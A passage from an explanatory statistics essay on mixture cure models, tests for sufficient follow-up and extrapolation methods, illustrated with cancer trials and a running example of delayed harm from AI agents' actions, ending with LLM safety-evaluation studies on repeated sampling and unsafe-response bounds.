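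The null hypothesis of their test is that follow-up falls short of this standard, so the test limits the same error as the q_n test. It relies on the assumptions that late events do not become more frequent with time and that an event is practically impossible after some outer limit. If more than 1% of the events are still to come, they must occur between the end of the record and that limit. Because the rate cannot rise later, it must still be fairly high when the record ends. The analyst estimates the rate at that point, and if it is clearly too low for more than 1% of the events to remain, follow-up is sufficient.

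Suppose the company has watched every action for three years, and engineers are confident that no harm in the running example takes more than five. If 1% of the harm were still to come over the remaining two years, harms would have to be arriving at least once every eight months. The true rate at three years is almost exactly that. The company would have to watch for somewhat longer before the log could pass the test, even though the 1% standard was met at 28 months. The test is cautious because it allows for the worst case, in which the remaining harms are spread evenly up to the five-year limit.

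In Yuen and Musta's simulations, a version of the test that smooths the estimated rate generally had an error rate closer to 5% than the q_n test did, and it was usually better at detecting sufficient follow-up. But they warn that their test and the older ones all pass too many short records when samples are small, most observations are censored and few subjects are susceptible. A log of a few hundred actions by a careful agent would meet all three conditions.

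The test's result depends heavily on the outer limit. For the 1,233 breast cancer patients, with all 347 months of data and ε set at 2.5%, follow-up was sufficient by the test if no death from the disease could come after 30 years (p = 0.007), but not if the limit was 40 years (p = 0.93). A limit of 30 years is only 13 months beyond the end of the record, so choosing it comes close to assuming the conclusion. Yuen and Musta advise taking a longer limit when in doubt and trying several. Oncologists can use decades of records to choose a limit, but nobody has comparable experience with the work of AI agents. The assumption that harms become steadily rarer would also fail for any harm tied to a yearly schedule.

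### A leukaemia trial that passes

Mudunkotuwa and colleagues analyse a trial in which the tests agree. Their data come from the 261 patients who received one of the drug combinations in S1203, a randomised trial for adults with acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-moving blood cancer. An event was death, a relapse, or the end of the initial treatment without remission. There were 174 patients who had an event and 87 who were censored. Doctors generally regard people who survive this cancer for five years as cured, so a cured group was plausible from the start.

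The longest observation lasted 7.28 years, but the last event came at 4.60 years, after which the Kaplan–Meier curve is flat at 0.327. A preliminary test rejected the hypothesis that nobody was cured and the plateau resulted only from censoring.

For the q_n test, the gap is 2,659 − 1,679 = 980 days. Counting back 980 days from the last event gives a window from day 699 to day 1,679, which contains 19 events. This is well above the critical value of 9.41, so follow-up passes as sufficient. (Maller and colleagues leave out the last event, which may make the count 18, but follow-up would still pass.) If follow-up had been too short, a count that high would occur about 0.5% of the time. The original gap test would give a chance of about three in a billion, which shows how much it overstates the evidence.

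The second check was RECeUS, a method that Selukar and Othus published in 2023. It starts by fitting several standard curves with and without a cured group and choosing the one that best balances fit against complexity. If the winner includes a cured group, the analyst calculates the ratio

r = S_u(τ) / S(τ),

the fraction of uncured patients still free of the event at the end of follow-up, divided by the same fraction for all patients. The method accepts a cure model if the estimated cured share is above 0.025 and r is below 0.05. In the running example, r would be 0.45 at six months and would fall below 0.05 at about 20 months.

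For S1203, the best curve was a Weibull with a cured share of 0.32 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.38). On that curve, only 0.2% of the uncured patients would still be event-free at 7.28 years. Dividing 0.002 by the overall 0.323 gives a ratio of 0.006, far below the threshold. The fitted share is also within a percentage point of the plateau, although the two methods use the data differently. RECeUS isn't a formal hypothesis test, as Silva-Resende and colleagues point out, so it has no guaranteed error rate. Unlike Maller and Zhou's approach, it also relies on a fitted delay curve.

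Mudunkotuwa and colleagues then redrew the same data as if the trial had stopped after one year. Events continue until shortly before the cutoff, and the curve has no plateau. At one year, about 51% of patients were free of an event, but the Weibull curve from the full record shows that 28% of the uncured had yet to have theirs. The ratio was 0.55, eleven times the threshold. Without assumptions about the delays, the one-year record would have been consistent with any cured share from 0 to 0.51. Six more years of follow-up showed that the share was about 0.32.

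Cutting a record short can strengthen the apparent support for a cure model. In a trial of bone marrow transplants with 48 patients and up to 1.6 years of follow-up, the full record offered little support for one. When the same researchers cut the record at one year, both the curve and the RECeUS check supported a cure model. The trial had followed patients actively for only the first year, and the researchers suspected that later events were recorded less consistently. A company that investigates its agents' mistakes closely for a few months and then relies on complaints would create the same kind of inconsistency in its log.

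A long maximum follow-up can also be falsely reassuring. Another group of 106 transplant patients passed the RECeUS check with a longest follow-up of 17.7 years, but their median follow-up was only 0.84 years. The precision of the plateau depends on how many people were actually watched long enough, whereas the strict condition requires only that someone could have been.

### Why each subgroup needs its own follow-up

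A log can have enough follow-up overall but too little for some of its actions. Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates*, point out that this can happen whenever events arrive faster in one group than in another. The faster group dominates the total, so the few slow events still missing hardly affect it.

Suppose that 97% of the harmful actions in a log have a mean delay of 6 months, and the other 3% affect rarely used code and have a mean delay of 24 months. After three years, about 0.9% of all the harm is still to come, which meets the 1% standard, but 22% of the harm in the rarely used code is still to come. If the true never-harmful share is 0.70 in both groups, the plateau for the rarely used code will be about 0.77. An analyst comparing the two groups' plateaus would again mistake slower harm for prevented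 harm.

This affects every regression of π on features of the action, because such a model uses each group's plateau as well as the overall one. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues note that the general proofs for these models assume sufficient follow-up at every combination of features. They also cite work on two-armed trials suggesting that sufficient follow-up in one arm may be enough, but extending this to many groups looks difficult.

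The obvious method is to test each group separately and accept the log only if all pass. This controls the error rate, but a log with many groups will rarely pass. If follow-up is sufficient in five groups and the test has an 80% chance of detecting this in each, all five will pass only 33% of the time. Yuen and colleagues propose a second method, which bases the decision only on the group where sufficient follow-up is least likely.

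For AI agents, the group with the shortest follow-up is usually the one that matters most. A company may have three years of records, but if it switched to a new model four months ago, it has followed the new model's actions for at most four months. The plateau from the older models may be sound, but it doesn't measure how often the new model causes harm that takes a year to appear.

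## Second view: infer the share earlier from assumptions about the delays

A company that switched to a new model four months ago will probably replace it before its record is long enough for the slowest harm to appear. Cancer researchers face the same problem over longer periods. Maller and colleagues cite a 2005 analysis of American registries by Tai and colleagues, who calculated how long it takes until less than 2.25% of the deaths from a cancer are still to come. The times ranged from 2.6 years for pancreatic cancer to 25.2 years for salivary gland cancer. For breast and thyroid cancer, even registry data going back to 1973 did not cover enough time.

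On the second view, analysts don't have to wait as long if they use information from outside the record. They might assume a formula for the delay curve, or only for its tail. They might know that some actions can no longer cause harm, or have years of experience with an earlier agent.

### What a formula for the delays adds

The proof that a short record cannot fix the never-harmful share π relied on attaching an arbitrary tail to the delay curve after follow-up ended at τ. Assuming a formula for the whole curve rules out arbitrary tails, so the analyst can estimate π before seeing the plateau. Suppose delays are exponential with rate λ, which is 1 divided by the mean delay. Harms then arrive at a rate of (1 − π)λe^(−λt). In the running example, where π is 0.70 and the mean delay is 6 months, this rate starts at 5% of all actions per month and falls by about 15% each month. The speed of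 the decline gives a λ of one sixth per month, and dividing 0.05 by one sixth gives an ever-harmful probability of 0.30.

The same holds for Weibull, gamma and lognormal delays. Their formulas are analytic functions, so any stretch of the curve, however short, determines the rest. If two versions of the model agreed exactly up to τ, they would also agree after τ and level off at the same height, which is π. This makes π identifiable even with a short follow-up, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would fix it at a single value. *Identifiability of cure models revisited* (Hanin and Huang, 2014) sets out general conditions under which the parameters of cure models can and cannot be estimated from censored records, and corrects some misconceptions in the earlier literature. But π would not be identifiable after six months if the curve had a separate rate for each year, because the first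 year's harms contain no information about the second year's rate.

Features of the actions can also help to identify π. Li, Taylor and Sy (2001) showed that the parameters of the standard model are identified except when the delays do not depend on the features and the ever-harmful probability can be any function of them. Suppose that 10% of small code changes and 20% of large ones have caused harm so far, with the same delays for both. The ever-harmful probabilities could be 0.15 and 0.30, or 0.40 and 0.80, because the data determine only their ratio. If change size takes many values, a logistic regression rules out such rescaling, because a logistic curve multiplied by a constant is no longer logistic. This is a dubious way to identify π, because the estimate then depends on the exact shape of a curve that most analysts choose for convenience.

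### How little information an early record contains

Identifiability is a statement about unlimited data. With exponential delays, the fraction of actions that have caused harm by time t is

(1 − π)(1 − e^(−λt)) ≈ (1 − π)λt × (1 − λt/2).

While t is small, the last factor is close to 1, so the harms follow a nearly straight line with slope (1 − π)λ. We can estimate 1 − π and λ separately only from the curvature, which comes from the λt/2 term.

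After one month of the running example, the 1,000 actions should have caused about 46 harms, 24 in the first half of the month and 22 in the second. A constant rate would give 23 in each half. That difference is too small to detect, so the record contains almost no information about π. After six months the slowdown is visible. If the analyst knows that delays are exponential and has the exact dates, a typical 95% interval for π runs from about 0.51 to 0.77. After twelve months it narrows to about 0.66 to 0.73.

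These intervals depend on knowing that the delays are exponential. The analyst could instead allow a Weibull curve, S_u(t) = exp(−(t/b)^a), which has a scale b that stretches the curve in time and one extra parameter, the shape a. The shape equals 1 for exponential delays, and when it is below 1 the rate of harm falls as an action ages. A Weibull model in which every action eventually causes harm, with a shape of 0.84 and a mean delay of three and a half years, predicts 111 harms in the first three months and 79 in the next three, compared with 118 and 72 for the true model. Even with exact dates, a typical six-month log would favour the true model by only about four to one, so the 1,000 actions can't rule out a π of zero. Six more months of follow-up typically would, because the odds against the best-fitting Weibull curve with no safe actions would then exceed 10,000 to one.

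Maller and colleagues describe this as near non-identifiability. When the Kaplan–Meier curve is still falling at the end of the record, the likelihood is almost flat over a wide range of parameter values, so the estimates are imprecise. They consider identifiability no problem in practice if the model has some structure and follow-up is sufficient, but the second view is meant to work without sufficient follow-up.

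### Extending the curve past the end of the record

A less demanding approach assumes something only about the tail of the delays. *Non-parametric cure rate estimation under insufficient follow-up using extremes* (Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom, 2018) takes this assumption from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events beyond the range of past data, such as extreme floods and market crashes. The theory shows that the tails of most common distributions follow one of a few patterns. An analyst who knows which pattern applies can measure how fast the Kaplan–Meier curve is flattening and estimate how much further it will fall.

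Their first correction was for heavy tails, in which very long delays are rare but not negligible. The number of harmful actions still silent then falls roughly as a power of time, so it shrinks by about the same factor each time the delay doubles. In a made-up case, π is again 0.70 and the fraction of harmful actions still silent after t months is 1/√t, from the first month onwards. That fraction would take 10,000 months, or more than 800 years, to fall to 1%.

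The fractions of all actions still harmless at 6, 12 and 24 months are 0.822, 0.787 and 0.761. The curve fell by 3.6 percentage points in the first doubling and 2.5 in the second, which is 0.71 times as much. If every later doubling also brings 0.71 times the previous drop, the remaining drops add up to 6.1 points and the curve will level off at 0.70. In general, for a fraction y between 0 and 1, such as one half, the estimate is

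r = [S(y²τ) − S(yτ)] / [S(yτ) − S(τ)]

π̂ = S(τ) − [S(yτ) − S(τ)] / (r − 1).

The correction for light tails, which Escobar-Bach and others published in 2022, uses equal steps of time instead of doublings. Let d₁ and d₂ be the drops in the two halves of a final window of length ε. If the drops keep shrinking at the same rate, all those from the start of the window onwards add up to d₁²/(d₁ − d₂), so

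π̂ = S(τ − ε) − d₁² / (d₁ − d₂).

In the running example, the drops in the first and second three months are 0.118 and 0.072, so the formula gives 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 after only six months. Exponential, Weibull, gamma and lognormal delays all count as light-tailed in this theory. Heavy-tailed delays, such as Pareto and log-logistic, are less common. The 2025 paper *Non-parametric cure models through extreme-value tail estimation* develops further estimators for both kinds.

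The figures below show why the choice between the two corrections matters. They use the same 24 months of follow-up for each kind of delay, and assume unlimited data and a true π of 0.70.

| Delays | Plateau at 24 months | Light-tailed correction | Heavy-tailed correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 6 months | 0.705 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Power law, 1/√t | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Applying the wrong correction to the exponential record gives a worse estimate than the uncorrected plateau, and applying it to the power-law record leaves most of the error. At 12 months, the heavy-tailed formula gives an impossible estimate of π on the exponential record, far below zero, because the last two drops are almost equal and r is therefore close to 1.

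Faults in code may have heavy-tailed delays, because a fault in a function that runs every hour will surface sooner than one in a function that runs twice a year. Even if each fault has a constant chance of surfacing per month, a wide spread in those chances across faults produces a heavy tail. If the chances follow a gamma distribution, for example, the delays follow a Pareto-type curve.

The estimate of π is also subject to chance error. In the power-law example, a log of 1,000 actions would contain about 36 harms between months 6 and 12 and 25 between months 12 and 24. Ordinary chance variation could put three of those harms on the other side of the 12-month mark, which would change the estimate to about 0.60 or 0.73, depending on the direction.

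*Nonparametric estimation of conditional cure models for heavy-tailed distributions* (Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom, 2019) deals with this by trying many values of y and choosing the one whose estimate is closest to all the others. This later version of the method also lets π and the tail vary with a feature of the patient. The paper tests it on 100 simulated samples of 2,000 people for each of three heavy-tailed distributions, with follow-up ranging from the time when a quarter of the events had occurred to the time when 95% had.

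The plateau always overstated the cured share. The corrected estimate came close to the true share once follow-up was between a fifth and two fifths of the way along that range, depending on the distribution. Its mean squared error, which counts both bias and random variation, was usually lower than the plateau's or about the same. The correction did less well where about 60% of people were cured, because there were fewer events from which to estimate the tail. A careful agent's never-harmful share would probably be higher than 60%. The simulations used only heavy-tailed delays, so they did not test the correction when that assumption is wrong.

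The method also doesn't remove the need for follow-up. The paper's theorems show that, with τ fixed, the estimate converges to an approximation of π as the data grow, and this approximation approaches the true π only as τ grows. For the light-tailed version, Maller and colleagues report good simulation results when follow-up was too short, and very little adjustment when it was long enough. Xie and colleagues based their test for sufficient follow-up on how small the adjustment is when follow-up is long enough.

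Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom also applied their method to 929 people with colon cancer. For recurrence, the corrected and uncorrected estimates of the cured share were close at all ages. For death, they were much further apart, which suggests that some patients would die after the study ended. A record can therefore be long enough for one outcome but too short for a later one. Similarly, a company's log of an agent's mistakes could be long enough to capture the first error message from each mistake but too short to capture the first customer complaint.

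### Calculating how long to wait

A fitted delay curve can also be used to plan the follow-up. A plateau read at time t overstates π by (1 − π)S_u(t), and Silva-Resende and colleagues ask for the earliest time at which this error is no more than a tolerance δ. For a Weibull curve, that means solving (1 − π)exp(−(t/b)^a) = δ, which gives

t = b × [−log(δ / (1 − π))]^(1/a).

An analyst can instead limit the fraction of the harm still to come to ε, and the required wait is then b × (−log ε)^(1/a). The two rules agree when ε = δ/(1 − π). If π is 0.70, an error of one percentage point corresponds to 3.3% of the harm still to come.

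The table applies the formulas to three Weibull curves. All have a mean delay of 6 months, and π is 0.70.

| Shape a | Scale b (months) | Plateau within one point of π | 1% of harm still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 12 months | 15 months |
| 1 (exponential) | 6 | 20 months | 28 months |
| 0.5 | 3 | 35 months | 64 months |

The average delay is therefore a poor guide to how long the company must wait. The shape of the delay distribution matters more, and it is hard to estimate from a short record. The Weibull curve described above, with a shape parameter of 0.84 and no safe actions, fits the six-month log nearly as well as the true model. Under that curve, it would take almost 20 years until only 1% of the harm remained, compared with 28 months under the true model.

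Simulations by Silva-Resende and colleagues show the same instability. In one setting, three quarters of subjects were cured and the true time until 1% of events remained was 4.15 units. When follow-up lasted at most 2 units, estimates of that time from samples of 100 averaged 10.3, with a standard deviation of 36. Estimates from samples of 10,000 averaged 4.22, with a standard deviation of 0.63. Extending follow-up to 5 units reduced the standard deviation for samples of 10,000 to 0.14. These results assume that delays follow a Weibull curve.

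Their prostate cancer data cover 30,743 patients, of whom 2,350 died of the disease within the 6.9 years of follow-up. The plateau was 0.826, and the cured share π estimated with the Weibull model was 0.769. On the fitted curve, the plateau would come within five percentage points of π after 8.8 years and within one point after 16.9. About 31% of the deaths predicted by the model would occur after 6.9 years, so much of the estimate is extrapolation. It does have some outside support. Tai and colleagues fitted a lognormal curve to data on younger men diagnosed in the 1970s and found a threshold of 24.6 years, close to the 23.8 years after which 1% of deaths remain under the Weibull model.

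For the 78 women with triple-negative breast cancer, the plateau of 0.624 and the fitted share of 0.622 were almost identical. The one-point standard required 58 months, well within the follow-up. Extrapolation added little because the last death came at 61 months and the curve was flat from then on. The method is most trustworthy in cases like this, where the first view would also have allowed an estimate. Silva-Resende and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong delay curve could distort any estimated time beyond the observed range, and they recommend repeating the calculation with different tolerances.

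### Actions that can no longer cause harm

We know from information outside the log that some silent actions are safe. Suppose an agent edits files in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and the company later destroys the sandbox without copying anything out of it. Those edits can no longer cause harm. The standard model doesn't use this information and treats them like any other silent action.

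Karakatsoulis (2024), in *A Generalized Mixture Cure Model Incorporating Known Cured Individuals*, extends the model to such cases. The medical examples include death in hospital, which is no longer possible for a patient who has gone home. A known-safe case gets a weight of zero in the EM algorithm, meaning no chance of belonging to the harmful group. The other silent cases become more suspicious, since some of the safe ones have left their ranks. Write S_c(t) for the fraction of never-harmful actions that nobody has yet identified as safe by time t. The probability that a silent, unidentified action is harmful is then

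w = (1 − π)S_u(t) / [πS_c(t) + (1 − π)S_u(t)].

In the running example, suppose that by month six the company has destroyed the sandboxes of half of the 700 never-harmful actions. It then knows that those 350 actions are safe. Another 460 actions are silent, and 110 of them will cause harm, so the chance that one of the 460 is never harmful is 76%, not the 86% that the standard formula gives. Without any assumption about delays, the six-month record allowed any π from 0 to 0.81, and the 350 known-safe actions narrow that range to 0.35 to 0.81.

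The extra information can make a large difference in small samples. Karakatsoulis simulated groups of 250 people in which about 30% were cured and about half of those were known to be cured. The constant term in the regression for whether the event happens had a true value of 2, and the new model's estimates of it averaged 2.4. The standard model's averaged 10.6, presumably because a few runs produced enormous values. With 500 people, the averages were 2.2 and 3.3. The new model improved only the estimates for whether the event happens, and its estimates of the effects on delay were slightly worse than the standard model's.

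A fixed deadline after which everyone is safe, such as the 30-day limit on purchases after an advertising click, also gave no benefit. Nobody is known to be safe before the deadline, so S_c is 1 and the weights are the same as in the standard model. If there are too few known-safe cases to estimate S_c, the analyst can record those cases as silent for longer than anyone else in the data and fit the standard model. This worked about as well in the simulations.

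For AI agents, though, known-safe actions may differ from the rest. Edits in a sandbox are safe because of where the agent made them, so they aren't evidence about changes that went live. An analyst should at least include the location as a feature. How soon the company deletes its sandboxes also affects π, because an early deletion can turn an action that would have caused harm into one that never will. If the company starts keeping its sandboxes longer, π may fall even though the agent is no worse.

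### Prior distributions and borrowed delay curves

Bayesian analysts express outside knowledge as a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each value of π and of the delay parameters before they look at the record. They multiply the prior by the likelihood to get the updated probabilities, called the posterior. This is a natural way to use earlier experience, but the prior has most influence when the record is short. With exponential delays, the six-month log is typically about eight times as probable if π is 0.70 as it is if π is 0.50. A team that had thought 0.50 eight times as probable as 0.70 beforehand would then consider the two values about equally probable.

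A prior that looks neutral can strongly favor extreme values. Papastamoulis and Milienos (2024), in *bayesCureRateModel*, provide software for a broad family of cure models. By default, it places priors on the regression weights and the delay parameters, but not directly on the cured share. Each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Using the same prior for the constant term of a logistic regression without features would imply a 65% chance that π is below 0.01 or above 0.99. Few people would choose that as a starting belief about an agent. Papastamoulis and Milienos also warn that the posterior can have several separate peaks, and that general-purpose software may settle on a minor one.

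Assumptions about delays may be easier to justify than assumptions about π. How long code takes to cause harm depends partly on how often each function runs, and that need not change when the company replaces the agent. A company with three years of data on its old agent could therefore use the old delay curve to correct the new agent's count for harms still to come, as Safari and colleagues did for purchases. In the running example, if the delay curve were known exactly, the 95% interval for π after six months would be about 0.66 to 0.74, which is as precise as a full year of data without the old curve.

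But the new agent may make subtler mistakes that take twice as long to surface. Only 39% of its harms would then have arrived by month six, and the same 190 harms would mean that π was 0.52. The borrowed curve would have produced a narrow interval around the wrong value. A prior that allows the new delays to differ from the old ones would represent the uncertainty better, but the estimate would lose much of its precision.

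### Whether the answer comes from the assumption

Critics of the second view object that it gets π from the part of the curve that nobody has observed. Two models can fit the record almost equally well and still give very different values of π, as the exponential and Weibull curves do after six months, so a good fit up to τ is no evidence about what happens afterwards. The exponential model's interval is narrow only because it leaves out the uncertainty about the formula, and a manager who sees "0.70, give or take 0.1" couldn't tell that.

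Defenders reply that people who read the plateau as π without extrapolating are also making an assumption, which is that no more harms will arrive. If harms are still arriving, the plateau overstates π. Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom make this point about medicine, where overstating the cured share makes a drug look better than it is. Even an uncertain correction may bring the estimate closer to the truth. Supporters of the first view can answer that they would report the plateau only as an upper limit, but a company that has to choose between two agents this month may need more than an upper limit.

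A company can soon check assumptions about delays against the number of harms they predict. For the next three months of the running example, the exponential model predicts 43 further harms, and the Weibull model with no safe actions predicts 66. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the actual count can help distinguish the models. An analyst can publish several models with their estimates of π, then discard those whose predictions for the following quarter turn out wrong.

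That check works for gradual tails, but it would not detect faults that surface only at the annual accounts, because every smooth curve fitted to the earlier months would miss them. Engineers can add a group for these faults to the model by hand, with its own delay, but the estimate of π would then depend on how many faults they believe are in that group.

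## Third view: report harm by a stated date and leave "never" out

Sceptics think the never-harmful share π is the wrong thing to estimate, because any estimate depends on beliefs about harms nobody has seen. They would report harm by a date, which is the probability that an action causes harm within a stated period that the record already covers. This is 1 − S(t), and the Kaplan–Meier curve gives it directly. In the running example it is 19% within six months, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 21%. Any π from 0 to 0.81 fits the six-month log and implies the same 19%, because the figure is the product (1 − π)(1 − S_u(t)) and can be estimated without separating the two factors.

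Doctors report five-year survival in the same way, and some go further and call a patient cured after five years. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe this as a convention about meaningful long-term survival, which is separate from the conditions for estimating a cured share.

Estimating the probability of harm by a date beyond the end of the record requires a model, but the choice of model matters less for a near date than for π. The exponential model and the Weibull model with no safe actions both fit the six-month log. Their estimates are 26% and 31% for harm within twelve months, 30% and 49% for harm within two years, and 30% and 100% for the ever-harmful probability.

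### Farewell's warning

Vern Farewell helped develop the modern cure model with a 1982 paper that used logistic regression for whether the event happens. In *Mixture models in survival analysis: Are they worth the risk?*, Farewell (1986) warned about models that divide a population into people who are highly susceptible to an event and others at much less risk.

Farewell recommended the likelihood function as an informative way to draw conclusions from such models. An analyst would then show how well each value of π fits the record, instead of giving only a best estimate and a margin of error. For the six-month log, a plot of the likelihood would clearly show that a Weibull curve with no safe actions fits almost as well as the true model.

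Sy and Taylor (2000), in *Estimation in a Cox Proportional Hazards Cure Model*, cite Farewell for the rule against using cure models indiscriminately. They ask for good empirical and biological evidence that some people cannot have the event, as well as long follow-up with few patients lost, and large samples. A flat curve provides only the empirical evidence. For agents, the equivalent of the biological evidence would be a reason why certain actions cannot cause harm.

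Nobody can observe that an event will never happen, so a flat curve shows a cured group only if the analyst also makes an assumption about the tail. *Bayesian Causal Machine Learning for Cure Models* (2026) explicitly assumes a known time after which the risk of the event is exactly zero. A weaker assumption is that the event rate among people who are still susceptible stays constant from that time on. Sceptics doubt both assumptions because a risk can keep shrinking for a very long time without reaching zero.

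### Small risks in place of a safe group

In statistics, a frailty is a hidden factor that multiplies an individual's risk. Sy and Taylor point out that their cure model is a special case of a frailty model, in which this factor is either 0 or 1. The sceptics' model instead lets the factor be any positive number, so many actions have a tiny risk but none has zero risk.

Prompts to a language model make a convenient example, because anyone can send the same prompt thousands of times. Suppose each prompt has a fixed chance p of producing an unsafe response each time, and that p varies across prompts as Beta(0.05, 1). Under this distribution, the fraction of prompts whose p is below x equals x^0.05. About 79% of prompts have a chance below 1%, and half have a chance below one in a million, but none has a chance of exactly zero. The expected fraction of prompts that are still clean after n samples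 is

E[(1 − p)ⁿ] = ∏ k / (k + 0.05), for k from 1 to n,

which is close to 0.97 × n^(−0.05) when n is large. That gives 87% after 10 samples, 77% after 100 and 61% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in sampling removes about 11% of the prompts that are left. Every prompt eventually fails, but it would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ samples of each before 90% of them had done so.

Setting p to exactly zero for every prompt whose chance of failure was below one in a million turns the same distribution into a true mixture, in which half the prompts can never fail. With a cutoff of one in ten thousand, 63% can never fail.

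| Samples per prompt | Clean if none are safe | Clean if 50% are safe | Clean if 63% are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| 100 | 77.3% | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| 10,000 | 61.4% | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| 1 million | 48.8% | 50.7% | 63.1% |
| 1 billion | 34.5% | 50.1% | 63.1% |

A record of 100 samples per prompt would not be enough to distinguish the three populations. With 10,000 samples per prompt, it would still take millions of prompts to tell the first from the second. Even with unlimited prompts and 10,000 samples per prompt, the heavy-tailed correction described above would correctly estimate a safe share of zero for the first population but give about 0.05 for the second, where the true share is 0.50.

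The failure rate falls in all three cases because the riskiest prompts fail early and leave the less risky ones, even though each prompt's own risk stays the same. If no prompts are safe, a prompt with 100 clean samples has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing on the next sample. After 10,000 clean samples, the chance is about 1 in 200,000.

The sceptics' best argument is that the near-term forecast is about the same whether half the prompts are safe or none are. In both cases, a prompt that has been clean for 10,000 samples has about a 3.4% chance of failing within the next 10,000. But the probability that it will never fail is 82% if half the prompts are safe and zero if none are. A forecast for a stated number of samples can therefore be reliable even when a claim that the prompt will never fail is not.

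Whether a one-in-a-million risk is negligible depends on how often people use the prompt. If a million people send it every day, it fails about once a day. Defenders of the mixture model may answer that "never" only needs to mean that the risk is negligible, but they would then have to say over how many uses or years, and that makes "never" a claim about harm by a date.

For language models, a risk of exactly zero may be uncommon. A model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and ordinary sampling gives every possible token a nonzero chance. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an algorithm that finds part of this risk without waiting for a failure. It searches the tree of possible responses, expands the branches that look most likely to turn harmful, and adds up the probabilities of those that do. The total is a guaranteed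 lower bound on the chance of a harmful response, and more computing can raise it but never lower it. A bound above zero proves that the prompt can produce a harmful response, but a bound of zero doesn't prove that it can't. One common setting, top-K sampling, does make some responses impossible, because it discards all but the K most likely tokens at each step.

An analyst can also allow for both a safe group and risks that vary among the rest, known as frailty. *Bayesian Semiparametric Mixture Cure (Frailty) Models* (Kızılaslan and Vitelli, 2025) does this for 417 melanoma patients, whose Kaplan–Meier curve levels off at about four years. In one model, the estimated cured share was 0.39 without frailty (95% interval 0.34 to 0.45) and 0.36 with it (0.29 to 0.44), and the two versions fitted about equally well. When the underlying event rate could also change twice over time, the version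 with frailty gave 0.34 (0.23 to 0.44). A second fitting method, with the simplest event rate, showed almost no effect of frailty. Allowing for varying risks could thus make the estimated cured share somewhat smaller or less certain, even with a visible plateau. All the versions included a cured group, so the comparison doesn't test whether one exists.

### A lower bound on the number of safe samples

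In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) take roughly the third view's approach, but for prompts instead of actions. They define the time to unsafe sampling as the number of responses a model generates up to and including the first unsafe one. A prompt with no unsafe response when sampling stops is right-censored. They predict a lower bound on this time for each prompt, set so that about 90% of new prompts will produce no unsafe response before their bound. They don't estimate how many prompts will never produce one.

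The researchers first train a model on prompts they have sampled many times, to estimate the chance p that a new prompt produces an unsafe response. If responses are independent, p determines the bound. For example, if p is 1 in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that the first unsafe response comes at the 106th sample or later.

The predictions may be wrong, so the researchers then calibrate them on a separate set of prompts. They try progressively higher bounds, estimate how often prompts fail before reaching them, and keep the highest bounds for which the estimated failure rate stays at or below 10%.

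Checking a bound of 1,000 means generating up to 1,000 responses, which takes too much computation to do for every prompt. The researchers therefore select prompts at random, sample responses to each one up to a high candidate bound, and skip the rest. A selected prompt that had a one-in-four chance of being chosen gets a weight of four. Large weights make the estimate erratic, so the researchers set the selection chances to keep the weights small on average while staying within a total budget.

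The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the fraction of new prompts that reach their bound is at least

1 − α − √[(2γ² + 5) × log(1/δ) / n],

where α is the target error rate, γ the largest weight allowed and n the number of calibration prompts. It holds even if the first predictions are poor or successive responses depend on one another.

The main experiment used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,442 sentences for testing whether models produce toxic text. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, was given the first half of each sentence and generated about 30 million completions in all. A classifier called Detoxify labelled each one. With about 19,900 calibration prompts, a largest weight of 2 and δ set at 5%, the formula guarantees coverage of about 86% for a target of 90%. Measured coverage was close to 90% at every budget, from an average of 10 samples per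 prompt to 1,200. The uncalibrated predictions were too conservative in this experiment but not conservative enough in a test on 100,000 simulated prompts, where the calibrated bounds also had coverage close to 90%.

The bounds have a ceiling, however safe the prompt. In the main experiment it was 2,400, twice the average budget of 1,200 samples per prompt. The ceiling is like the end of follow-up, and the method doesn't cover anything beyond it.

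Davidov and colleagues also warn that the 90% applies to all prompts together. Among the prompts with the highest bounds, which a developer would most like to trust, 90% may not reach their bounds. The guarantee also assumes that new prompts resemble the old ones, and it concerns what Detoxify labels as toxic, which may differ from what a person would.

### Failures that five samples miss

Many safety tests sample each prompt only a few times. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) measured the failures this misses. They sent the 5,694 prompts of AIRBench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies, to two small open models. They sampled each prompt 5 times, then 150 times in a separate run.

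| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 samples | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 samples | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed, 5 samples | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed, 150 samples | 1,554 | 290 |
| Clean after 5, failed in the 150 | 790 of 4,923 (16.0%) | 214 of 5,610 (3.8%) |

Five samples were enough to measure the overall rate of unsafe responses, but they missed about half of the Qwen prompts and most of the Gemma prompts that failed in the longer run.

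These results don't show whether the remaining prompts are safe. A Beta(0.05, 0.61) distribution with no safe prompts gives expected counts of 807 failing Qwen prompts after 5 samples and 1,566 after 150, close to the observed 771 and 1,554. Setting the risk to zero wherever it is below one in ten thousand would make 60% of the prompts permanently safe, but would change the expected count after 150 samples by only two or three prompts.

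Errors by the automatic judge add to the uncertainty. GPT-4o-mini classified responses as safe or unsafe, and its labels matched a human's on 80% of 200 checked responses. About a fifth of the responses it flagged were not failures according to the human. False alarms also become more likely as each prompt is sampled more. If the judge flagged one safe response in 1,000, about 14% of prompts that could never fail would be flagged at least once in 150 samples. The Gemma result suggests that false alarms were rarer than that for Gemma, or fell mostly on a few prompts. But a prompt that can never fail and gets an occasional false alarm looks the same in the data as one with a tiny risk of failure.

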